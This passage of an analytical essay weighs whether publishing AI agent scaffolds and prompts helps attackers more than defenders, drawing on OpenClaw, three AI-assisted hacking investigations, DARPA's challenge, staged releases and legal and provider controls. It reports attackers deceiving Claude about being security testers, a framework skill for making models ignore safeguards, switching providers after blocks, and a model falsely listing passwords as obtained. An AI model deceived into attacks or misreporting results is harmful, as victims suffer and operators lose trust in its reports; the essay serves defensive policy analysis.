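The number of copies reachable from the internet fell by about 53% between SecurityScorecard's peak count in February and the count on 31 March. Warnings may have contributed, but the two counts come from different scanners, and some people probably lost interest. Hiding an agent from the internet also doesn't stop it from obeying a malicious email.

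Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* announced a major new version at the end of August, with work from 933 contributors, 569 of them new. The new version handled passwords and other secrets better and improved the isolation of parts of the system, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026). Another release followed in October, and the documentation now has pages on trust boundaries, policies and secrets.

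Until then the project had published 106 releases in 230 days. Version 2.0 took nearly seven weeks to finish, so fixes included only in that version took longer than usual to reach users.

Version 2.0 is also much easier to install. It can use a person's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, leaves most settings until later and lets the user finish setup by talking to the agent. This will bring in more of the inexperienced people Steinberger once told to stay away. The maintainers say users complained when agents' access to a machine was restricted, but looser restrictions risked security incidents. In the invented example with ten thousand builders, easier installation brings in more new builders, and safer defaults reduce the accidents each one causes. OpenClaw's maintainers are doing both, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect.

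## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open recipes

OpenClaw's history is mainly evidence about careless owners and about criminals who attacked other people's agents. Criminals who run their own agents are harder to study. An AI company may notice one among its customers, or someone may find a server that an attacker left open to the internet. But a company sees only the use of its own models, and careful attackers don't leave servers open. Both methods would probably miss someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, so the known cases may leave out many of the attackers who depend most on published material.

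### What three attackers copied

Three investigations are detailed enough to distinguish what the attacker copied from what the attacker built. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes works for the Chinese state. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a thief who broke into company firewalls in January and February 2026. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an operator in Zhuhai, China, whose agent was running in May 2026.

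| | GTG-1002 | Firewall thief | Zhuhai operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Professional, well-funded team | Low to medium | Self-described security researcher |
| Main models | Claude | DeepSeek and Claude | DeepSeek |
| Scaffold | Its own, built around Claude Code | A published one, then its own | A published one, with added skills |
| Break-ins | A handful, among about 30 targets | More than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries | None by the agent; 14 systems by hand |

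GTG-1002 took the least from published recipes. Its programmers wrote their own framework around Claude Code, used the Model Context Protocol to connect it to other software, and relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use every day. Anthropic says the custom work went into joining these parts, not into new methods of attack. The operators falsely told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

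Anthropic estimates that the model then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. It also listed passwords as obtained when they didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

Keeping agent recipes private would hardly have hindered a group like this. It could build what it needed, which put it above what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Anthropic still expected the method to spread because its parts were easy to get. Anthropic's own account may help the method spread, since it includes a simplified diagram of the framework and explains how the attackers divided the work. Richards built Auto-GPT after reading much less. Anthropic published the account to warn defenders, and there is no sign yet that an attacker has used it as a plan.

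The firewall thief, who may have been a small group, is closer to the kind of person a published recipe could make dangerous. AWS found that the thief could run standard tools but could not repair them when they failed. Ian Williams's *AI Autopsy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the thief was using HexStrike AI, an open-source program that connects a language model to security-testing tools. Within eight weeks the thief had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON, which sent information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude and got back attack plans. A companion program automated the scanning, and CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026) reports that one deployment of it processed 2,516 targets.

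Those eight weeks give a rough idea of how much the recipe helped. If the thief's AI services could have produced ARXON without an example to follow, HexStrike saved the thief a couple of months at most. But the thief may have learned from HexStrike what such a system should do, which would have made ARXON easier to build. The thief's attack plans also referred to academic research on offensive agents. AWS took this as a sign that the thief followed the literature, but a language model wrote the plans and may have added the references on its own.

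The thief got in through weak security, not because of HexStrike or ARXON. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak or reused passwords, and no second check on who was logging in. Where victims had installed their updates and closed unneeded connections, the thief mostly failed and moved on. Anthropic had warned in November that less experienced groups might soon mount large attacks, and this one was large, though it had very little depth.

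The Zhuhai operator used a published recipe, Hermes Agent, almost unchanged. Hermes Agent is a general-purpose open agent framework, comparable to OpenClaw, that takes orders through Telegram and can use a computer's command line. The operator added two skills for finding and attacking systems. The framework already included a third, for getting models to ignore their safeguards.

In the one session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent chose its own targets, downloaded attack code that other people had published, and dropped one line of attack when it stopped looking promising, but it didn't break into anything. The operator's successes came from manual work, which included stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. The most persistent effort, against a government body in Malaysia, was also manual. When asked to share some files, the agent made the operator's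 whole working folder public, which is how Unit 42 discovered the operation.

Unit 42 calls the failure narrow because only details of the targets' configuration stopped the attack. One of those details was a login requirement on the targets' web forms, which is a common setting, and Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks. However, the operator had deleted at least one list of targets, so the agent may have done better in sessions that nobody has seen.

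The choice of model is the more worrying part of the case. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company disabled an account it linked to the operator. But the operator could continue with DeepSeek, because Hermes Agent, like OpenClaw, works with models from many providers.

### Attack frameworks, adverts and boasts

HexStrike and similar programs are recipes written for security work, and their publishers present them as tools for testing one's own defences. Criminals have also discussed them a great deal. In September 2025 the security company Check Point described forum posts whose writers said they were using HexStrike against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment. These posts show interest, but people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate.

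Better evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), because Google can see what people ask its Gemini models to do. APT31, a hacking group based in China, tried HexStrike with Gemini and had the model analyse test results for particular American targets. Google disabled the group's accounts and doesn't say that the work led to a break-in. The report also mentions an advertised tool that was supposed to create and maintain autonomous agents and had the same name as Richards's program, AutoGPT. Google had seen no evidence of anyone using those abilities in a real attack.

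The seller of a criminal service called Xanthorox claimed that it ran on its own model. Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran are using* quotes Google's finding that it was HexStrike and three other open-source products connected to commercial models. The seller had assembled them for customers who might not have managed it themselves. Publishing such tools can therefore help people who would never read a repository, although such a service stops working if the companies behind the models notice it.

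CyberStrikeAI combines more than a hundred security tools with prepared roles and skills for an agent. Its China-based developer first published it on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the program was running on the server that Amazon had linked to the firewall thief, and that this server had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices. This evidence doesn't show that the thief used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks, although The Hacker News (2026) concluded that he or she did. Team Cymru last saw the program on that server on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended, and AWS doesn't mention it. The thief may have tried CyberStrikeAI and preferred something else.

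Still, a free program had reached a criminal's server within 83 days of its release. Team Cymru counted 21 addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. It interprets this as a sharp rise in operational use and expects Chinese state hackers to adopt the program. The count gives little support for either conclusion, since it doesn't separate attackers from security testers or students. GitHub stars are no better as evidence. The Zhuhai operator's agent picked one piece of attack code partly because it took the code's 258 stars as a sign that many people were using it successfully, but the agent had no success with it.

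Attackers' use of public recipes can make them easier for defenders to find. Team Cymru could find those 21 servers because CyberStrikeAI sends its name to anyone who connects, and nobody could have searched for ARXON that way before its files leaked. But using common tools can also make attackers harder to distinguish from legitimate users. AWS warns that lists of suspicious software are of limited use against the firewall thief, who used the same open-source programs as legitimate testers.

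In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen any state-backed group gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. That change concerns AI in general, and most of it may have nothing to do with published scaffolds.

### A competition that made publication a condition

The largest deliberate attempt to give defenders open recipes is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and the rules required the finalists to publish theirs. For the final in August 2025, DARPA planted flaws in widely used programs. By its count, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and produced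 repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

At that price, a volunteer project could afford to check its own code. A criminal could afford to search it too, and wouldn't need the half of the system that writes repairs. In the final, the seven systems together found 18 real flaws but had repairs ready for only 11, so an attacker running them all would have learned of more flaws than a defender could have fixed right away. The attacker would still have had to turn each flaw into a working attack, which was the harder part for weaker models in the tests of Mythos Preview.

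DARPA and ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, offered the teams another $1.4 million to get their systems used on software that matters to critical infrastructure. The need for this prize suggests that adoption can be slow after publication, even when the software is free and has just done well in public. None of the investigations described above connects an attack to one of the released systems. That is mildly reassuring, but attackers could also use simpler programs such as HexStrike.

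### Whether inspection improves a design

Supporters of openness also argue that people inspect a documented design, find its faults and improve it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, offers an unusually careful example. The study put six models through four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals. Each model answered directly and then inside three common scaffolds:

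- a ReAct loop with a few simple tools
- a pair in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer
- "map-reduce", in which the model splits a question into parts, separate copies work on the parts, and a last call combines their answers

Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after removing faulty records. Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drop of 7.3 percentage points between direct questions and map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

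This happened because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The copies doing the work answered as if the question were open-ended, and the last call had to turn their replies back into a choice. An inbox agent could fail in the same way. If its owner writes "pay this invoice, or ask me first if it's over £1,000", and the copy that handles payments receives only the first half, the agent may pay a large bill without asking.

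Much of the loss may come from the measurement rather than the models' behaviour. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, scores for resisting flattery were 19.6 points higher and scores on bias were 4.8 points higher. The two formats also needed different marking methods, which may account for some of the gap. A drop of 7.3 points on such a test doesn't mean a real map-reduce agent misbehaves 7.3 points more often.

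Gringras tried a version of map-reduce that adds the answer options to the instructions for each copy of the model. A broader remedy is to give each copy the whole question and combine their answers. In the format experiment, models in a scaffold of that kind gave 772 acceptable answers to 1,100 multiple-choice questions, the same number as when asked directly. With open questions, they gave 837 in the scaffold and 843 when asked directly. This remedy is only partial, because it doesn't divide the work, and map-reduce is meant for work too large for one copy.

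A corrected scaffold may also suit some models better than others. On the questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who tests a scaffold with only one model before publishing it therefore can't promise similar results to people who use it with another.

The study supports the argument for inspection. Because the pattern was public, an outsider could build it, measure it and trace the loss to missing text. The study also shows how much work inspection takes. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because the wrong version of Gemini had produced them, and found a scoring error that had created a false gap of 48 points. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models under test, so Gringras asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

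Finding a flaw helps users only if someone fixes it, and maintainers of open agent tools don't always do so. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a flaw in a sample database connector for the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, which had published the connector and since archived it, said it didn't plan to fix the flaw. Other developers had already made more than 5,000 copies of the code on GitHub. A company may reasonably stop maintaining a sample, but beginners are likely to copy it. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often maintainers leave flaws unfixed.

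The makers of n8n, a program for automating workflows, did better, releasing fixes for both of the flaws that the Zhuhai operator's agent later tried to use. In May, the agent checked about 40 Chinese installations of n8n, many of which didn't respond, and found three still running vulnerable versions. One was on version 1.18, about a hundred versions behind 1.121, which contained the last of the fixes. Some OpenClaw installations also remained unpatched after fixes were released.

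### The value of a head start

Attackers can use a recipe on the day it appears, while defenders have to wait for owners to install repairs. The longer owners take, the more this difference favors attackers.

Suppose many copies of a program have a flaw and a repair already exists. Owners install the repair at a steady rate that halves the number of vulnerable copies every *h* months. Attackers who can copy a recipe start immediately, while those who have to write their own start *d* months later, when fewer vulnerable copies are left. Total exposure is the number of months that attackers can reach each vulnerable copy, added up over all copies. The delay multiplies this total by 2^(−*d*/*h*).

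Publication might also help defenders and bring the halving time down from *h* to some shorter time *k*. The two effects cancel when

*k* = *h* × 2^(−*d*/*h*).

The firewall thief took up to eight weeks to replace HexStrike, so two months is a plausible value for *d*.

| Time for owners to repair half the copies, without publication | Time that publication must bring it down to, to break even |
|---|---|
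| 1 month | About 1 week |
| 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | 10.7 months |

Secrecy helps a lot when owners make repairs quickly, because most of the vulnerable copies are gone before attackers have built anything. Publication would have to make those owners four times as fast to compensate. When owners are slow, the two months attackers need to build a substitute make little difference, and publication offsets the harm it does if it speeds up repairs by a tenth or a fifth. The calculation assumes that every attacker would eventually build a substitute. If some would give up, secrecy helps more than the table shows.

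However, an open recipe may not get patches installed any faster. The systems from DARPA's competition shorten the time it takes to find a flaw and write a patch. For n8n, both steps were done, and the remaining delay came from owners who hadn't updated. An open recipe would reduce that delay only if owners used it to check their own machines, or if the agent could install updates for them. Owners who are a hundred versions behind seem unlikely to check their machines.

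The firewall owners did not need a software fix. AWS advised them to take the login page off the internet, change common passwords and require a second proof of identity, and they could have done all of this before HexStrike became known. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), AWS published its account on 20 February, two days after the campaign ended. The attacker needed one working system to try thousands of firewalls, while organisations in more than 55 countries each had to change their own settings to keep the attacker out.

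## Ways to publish a recipe in part, late or with safeguards

A builder can publish part of a recipe and keep the rest private. The team behind an inbox agent, for example, might have code, prompts, logs of what the agent did with real mail, test mailboxes and scores, and could publish any of these without the others. It could also wait before publishing, or first change the agent so that it does less damage when people use it carelessly.

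| Option | What the builder withholds | From whom | For how long | How a determined copier gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Nothing | Nobody | Not at all | No need to |
| Publish results and tests | The agent | Everyone outside the team | Usually with no end date | Build an agent and adjust it until it scores as well on the published tests |
| Redact prompts and transcripts | Exact wording, and the record of what went wrong | The public | Usually with no end date | Write new prompts and watch the agent fail |
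| Delay until flaws are fixed | Details that would help an attack | Everyone except the people making the repair | Until the repair, or a deadline | Work out the flaw from the repair, then attack systems that haven't installed it |
| Give access on request | The sensitive part | Anyone the builder turns down | As long as the builder keeps checking requests | Give a false reason, or get a copy from someone approved |
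| Publish with restrictive defaults | Nothing | Nobody | Until the user changes a setting | Change the setting or delete the check |

A partial release can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone from copying the recipe. Copying only has to take more time or money than most people would spend, and past partial releases have differed a great deal in how much of either it took.

### GPT-2's release in stages

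In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size in August. They followed OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restriction therefore kept the public from getting a model of that size for about six months.

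Staged release worked as well as it did for language models partly because a small model is weaker than a large one. An agent recipe has no obvious small version. Publishing only an old release may withhold very little, since the early releases of Qwen Code did about as well as the later ones. The team with the inbox agent could first publish a version that only reads and sorts mail, and add the tools for sending and deleting later, but anyone with a coding agent could add those tools in an afternoon. A missing prompt also costs much less to replace than a missing model.

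### Two agents with missing prompts

The 2023 paper *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* describes Coscientist, an agent that used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and run them on laboratory equipment. In one test it chose the reagents for two well-known reactions and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program contained a wrong command for the heating device, so Coscientist read the robot's documentation, corrected the program and made both products.

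The team withheld the full data, code and prompts because of safety concerns. It promised to release them after the United States developed regulations on AI and its scientific uses, but it didn't specify which regulations would count, so the delay has no clear end. Journal reviewers could use the agent through a web application, and the public got a simpler version that may not produce the same results.

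According to the same statement, people can also reproduce the work with agent frameworks that others are actively developing. If so, the restriction provides little protection. The claim is at least plausible, because another group built a comparable chemistry agent, ChemCrow, and both teams posted their first drafts in April 2023. It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt Coscientist itself. Doing so would also require the robot and the chemicals, which are harder to get than a prompt.

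Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) withheld much less in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave agents 15 publicly known flaws, each with its official description, and asked them to break into test copies of the affected software. The agent succeeded on 87% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts when it used GPT-4, but on none when it used any of nine other models, eight of them open.

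Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publication, and the company asked them not to release their prompt publicly. They withheld it but offered it on request. They published the name of the framework they used, the list of tools, the length of the program (91 lines) and the length of the prompt (1,056 tokens). They also described the prompt's main message, which encouraged the agent to be creative, keep trying and change its approach.

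The 1,056-token prompt may have been the valuable part. Another group's hacking agent had done substantially worse, and Fang and colleagues guessed that the difference was largely due to the prompt. They couldn't check, because the other group hadn't released its agent's details either. But replacing the prompt would have been cheap. A run cost $3.52 on average, so testing a home-made prompt five times on each of the 15 flaws would have cost about $264, not counting the work of setting up the software.

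The paper also suggests how to improve the agent. When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions of the flaws, success fell to 7%, and they noticed that the agent usually picked one type of attack and never went back to try another. They suggested adding sub-agents. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, summarises subsequent work in which a system with a planner and sub-agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on flaws without a published description. The suggestion was probably more useful to other builders than the prompt, and redacting a prompt does not remove such advice from a paper.

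In September 2025 a different group released the kind of material that Fang and colleagues had held back. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a set of agents that recreate known vulnerabilities, and comes with the source code, instructions for running it, the agents' conversations and the finished exploits. CVE-GENIE differs from the 2024 agent, and its output also helps defenders test their own systems. Still, Fang and colleagues' caution delayed the release of this kind of material by at most 17 months.

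Neither the 2024 result nor the redaction deserves too much credit. *FORGE* reports that the best system scored 13% on a later benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications. The 87% score in 2024 may have depended a good deal on which 15 flaws were tested.

### Waiting for repairs

Delayed publication has its best record in computer security, where a flaw usually has an owner who can fix it. Google's KernelCTF programme pays researchers who demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel, and in many cases it publishes the attack code after a grace period that lets the kernel's developers fix the flaw first. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) used 100 of those cases to test whether agents could reproduce kernel flaws, with the published attacks as an answer key.

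Researchers can also delay naming the software in which they found flaws. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on automated security review, describes reporting new flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, with a working demonstration where that was safe. The paper does not name any project that hasn't fixed or acknowledged its flaw, and it leaves out the details needed to reproduce the flaw. This protects the software's users while letting readers judge the method.

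Delaying publication is less useful when a recipe attacks publicly known flaws. Fang and colleagues' agent needed only a published description of the flaw and a system whose owner hadn't installed the patch. Waiting for a patch would usually have gained nothing, because the developers had already made one.

Flaws in the scaffold itself are another reason to delay publication. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* reports that OpenClaw averaged almost six new advisories a day between the end of January and mid-May. A team that waited until nobody could find a flaw might never publish, so it makes more sense to test privately for a fixed period and announce the deadline in advance.

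### Access for some people

Fang and colleagues offered material on request, and ARC Evals did the same with its unpublished transcripts. This lets other researchers check the work, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and Fang and colleagues gave no criteria. A prompt of 1,056 tokens is also easy to forward by email, so the builder depends on every recipient to keep it private.

Hosted access reveals less than publishing the code. Coscientist's reviewers, for example, could try the agent and verify the paper's statements without receiving its code. The builder can also keep records, limit what the agent will do and withdraw access. But a user can sometimes get the agent to reveal its instructions, as happened to Swan AI. Running a service also costs money, and outsiders are less likely to find faults in code they can't see.

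For the inbox agent, it might be sensible to publish the test mailboxes and scores but let only a few outside researchers attack a hosted copy. The builder would learn about many of the agent's weaknesses while still able to fix every copy. However, a public project might attract more volunteers, and an unknown hobbyist may struggle to find even three researchers with time to help.

### Safeguards in the package

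A builder can also publish everything and make it easy to run the agent safely. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on OpenClaw agents in healthcare, comes with an open-source package that includes sandboxed workloads, a separate program to handle credentials, a list of the network addresses each agent may contact, and instructions for securing the machine. The team also gave its findings to OpenClaw's maintainers.

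Such a package helps people who install it, but those who copy the recipe carelessly need it most and are the least likely to look for it. It therefore does more good when it is built into the main program and turned on by default. Users may still turn it off, as many did with OpenClaw's check on insecure connections.

Safeguards built into an agent are better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* reports that ChemCrow follows safety rules in its code and prompts, and stops if it judges a proposed reaction dangerous. This check can save an inexperienced chemist from an accident, but a malicious chemist who has the code can delete it.

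In the invented example with ten thousand builders, each new builder added 1.1 units of expected harm, of which accidents made up 0.1. Suppose perfect defaults prevented every accident, both among new builders and among those who would have used another framework. Publication would then reduce expected harm if more than about 91% of copiers would have built an agent anyway, down from 95.7% in the original example. Defaults would therefore help, but the decision would still depend mainly on how many malicious people the recipe equips.

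### What a conference asks

Someone other than the builder could check these choices before publication. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* suggests safety assessments at publication as one way to control dual-use risk, the risk that people use useful research to cause harm. Machine-learning researchers already fill in a similar checklist for the NeurIPS conference, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It lists language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples but doesn't mention agents or scaffolds.

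Researchers who release agent software can therefore answer that the safeguards question doesn't apply to them. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that rewrite programs so that graphics processors spend less time waiting for one another. The paper answers "N/A", saying the code "poses no dual-use risk". *Build-and-Find* gives the same answer for its test harness.

Both answers are reasonable on misuse. CUCo would be of little use to a thief. But it made some AI workloads up to 1.57 times as fast, for less than $10 in model fees per workload, and its team has released the code. People who worry about faster general progress would count that as a risk, but the safeguards question doesn't cover it. An earlier question on the checklist covers harmful effects more broadly, and researchers answering it are supposed to point out any direct path to a harmful use. Varadharajan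 and colleagues answer "N/A" there too, though they acknowledge that more efficient training could speed up harmful applications as well as beneficial ones.

Both papers date from 2026, so the gap is recent. NeurIPS may revise the wording, and other conferences may have different rules. Adding "agents" to the list of examples would be easy and would at least make the team that built a hacking scaffold explain its safeguards.

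The checklist encourages teams to release their code with the exact commands needed to run it. A paper without code is also acceptable if readers have another reasonable way to verify the results, such as access to a hosted model. A team can therefore withhold a risky scaffold without breaking the conference's rules.

### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act imposes few duties on the publisher of a scaffold. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A scaffold can't do that without a model, so it arguably isn't an AI system until somebody connects one. Even if a scaffold does count as an AI system, Article 2 exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone markets or uses them as high-risk systems or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The Act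 has a separate open-source exemption for general-purpose models, which requires publishing the weights. A scaffold has no weights, so neither that exemption nor the duties it waives apply.

The person who runs the copy may have no duties either, since the Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A hobbyist's inbox agent would usually fall outside it. But a company that adapted the same agent to rank job applicants would probably be operating a high-risk system, and would then have most of the duties. Article 25 exempts people who publish open-source tools from signing an agreement to help such a company comply.

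American state laws on frontier AI apply to developers based on the models they train. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also covers developers of very large models. Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw without training a model, so such laws would not have applied to him. OpenAI is a frontier developer because of its models, whether or not it publishes Codex's code.

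Under these laws, nobody has to report it when a small team publishes a scaffold that makes somebody else's model much better at breaking into computers. Other laws still apply to the break-ins and may make a publisher liable for knowingly helping a criminal, but they mostly take effect after the harm is done.

### Control outside the recipe

Even after a recipe is public, other people can limit what its copies do. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes several levels at which OpenClaw may stop a dangerous command. The model can refuse to write it, the program's permission rules can block it, or the user can decline to approve it. The owner of a copy controls the last two, so only the model's refusal can stop a malicious owner's command.

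**Model providers** can train their models to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. When Fang and colleagues ran their experiment, these controls covered every model that succeeded, because the only one was GPT-4, which OpenAI ran. They cover much less now. *ReproBench* (2026) asked five models to reproduce 30 known vulnerabilities from scratch and scored each on its best of three attempts. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came first with an average of 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 50.0. The models got nearly full marks for triggering the flaw in the real software in only 11 of the 150 pairings of model and vulnerability. The tasks differ from those of 2024, but open models clearly no longer score zero at this kind of work.

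An open-weight model can run outside any provider's control. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a summary by arxiviq, describes an experiment in which a self-spreading program ran on a local open-weight model without using any company's service.

Users can weaken provider control by switching between companies, even without open weights. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* tested OpenClaw on both an OpenAI model and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and a user banned by one provider can change models in the same way. If a user spreads the work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, each sees only part of what the agent is doing. Providers could share information about closed accounts, but that would have little effect on any provider that didn't take part.

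**Hosting companies** can remove a repository, a malicious skill or a rented server. In March 2021 GitHub took down a researcher's working attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers while criminals were breaking into unpatched servers. Removing a recipe makes it harder to find, but copies remain. Shutting down a server stops the agent on it until the owner moves it to another company's server or a laptop at home. Removal works better in skill registries, since beginners tend to get skills from the place the program suggests. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026), a draft for discussion in web-standards groups, proposes that skills declare what data they use and whom they contact, and that the riskiest undergo a security review first.

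**Credentials** are a more dependable limit, because a recipe never includes them. A mail company can offer an agent a key that lets it read and sort messages but not delete or forward them. It can also require a second proof of identity before anyone connects a new agent, and cancel a key if someone uses it to download ten years of mail at three in the morning. These measures work whatever model or scaffold the agent uses. They don't prevent harm that needs no special access, such as a post attacking a stranger on an ordinary blog.

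**Identification** is meant to address that kind of harm. Di Maio proposes that agents disclose that they aren't human and carry an identity traceable to a responsible owner, even if the owner uses a pseudonym. Scott Shambaugh could then have complained to someone as soon as Rathbun's post appeared. But an operator who wants to stay hidden can remove the identification from an open program. Di Maio also leaves open whether such a scheme could work without a central register.

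The draft's speed limits have a similar weakness. The gateway would enforce a hard cap on an agent's actions, which the agent's own settings couldn't override. In OpenClaw, the gateway runs on the owner's machine and its code is public, so the cap would stop an agent that had gone wrong, but the owner could remove the cap. A limit that the owner can't remove has to be enforced by the service the agent is using. For example, a mail company can refuse the thousandth message in an hour without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it.
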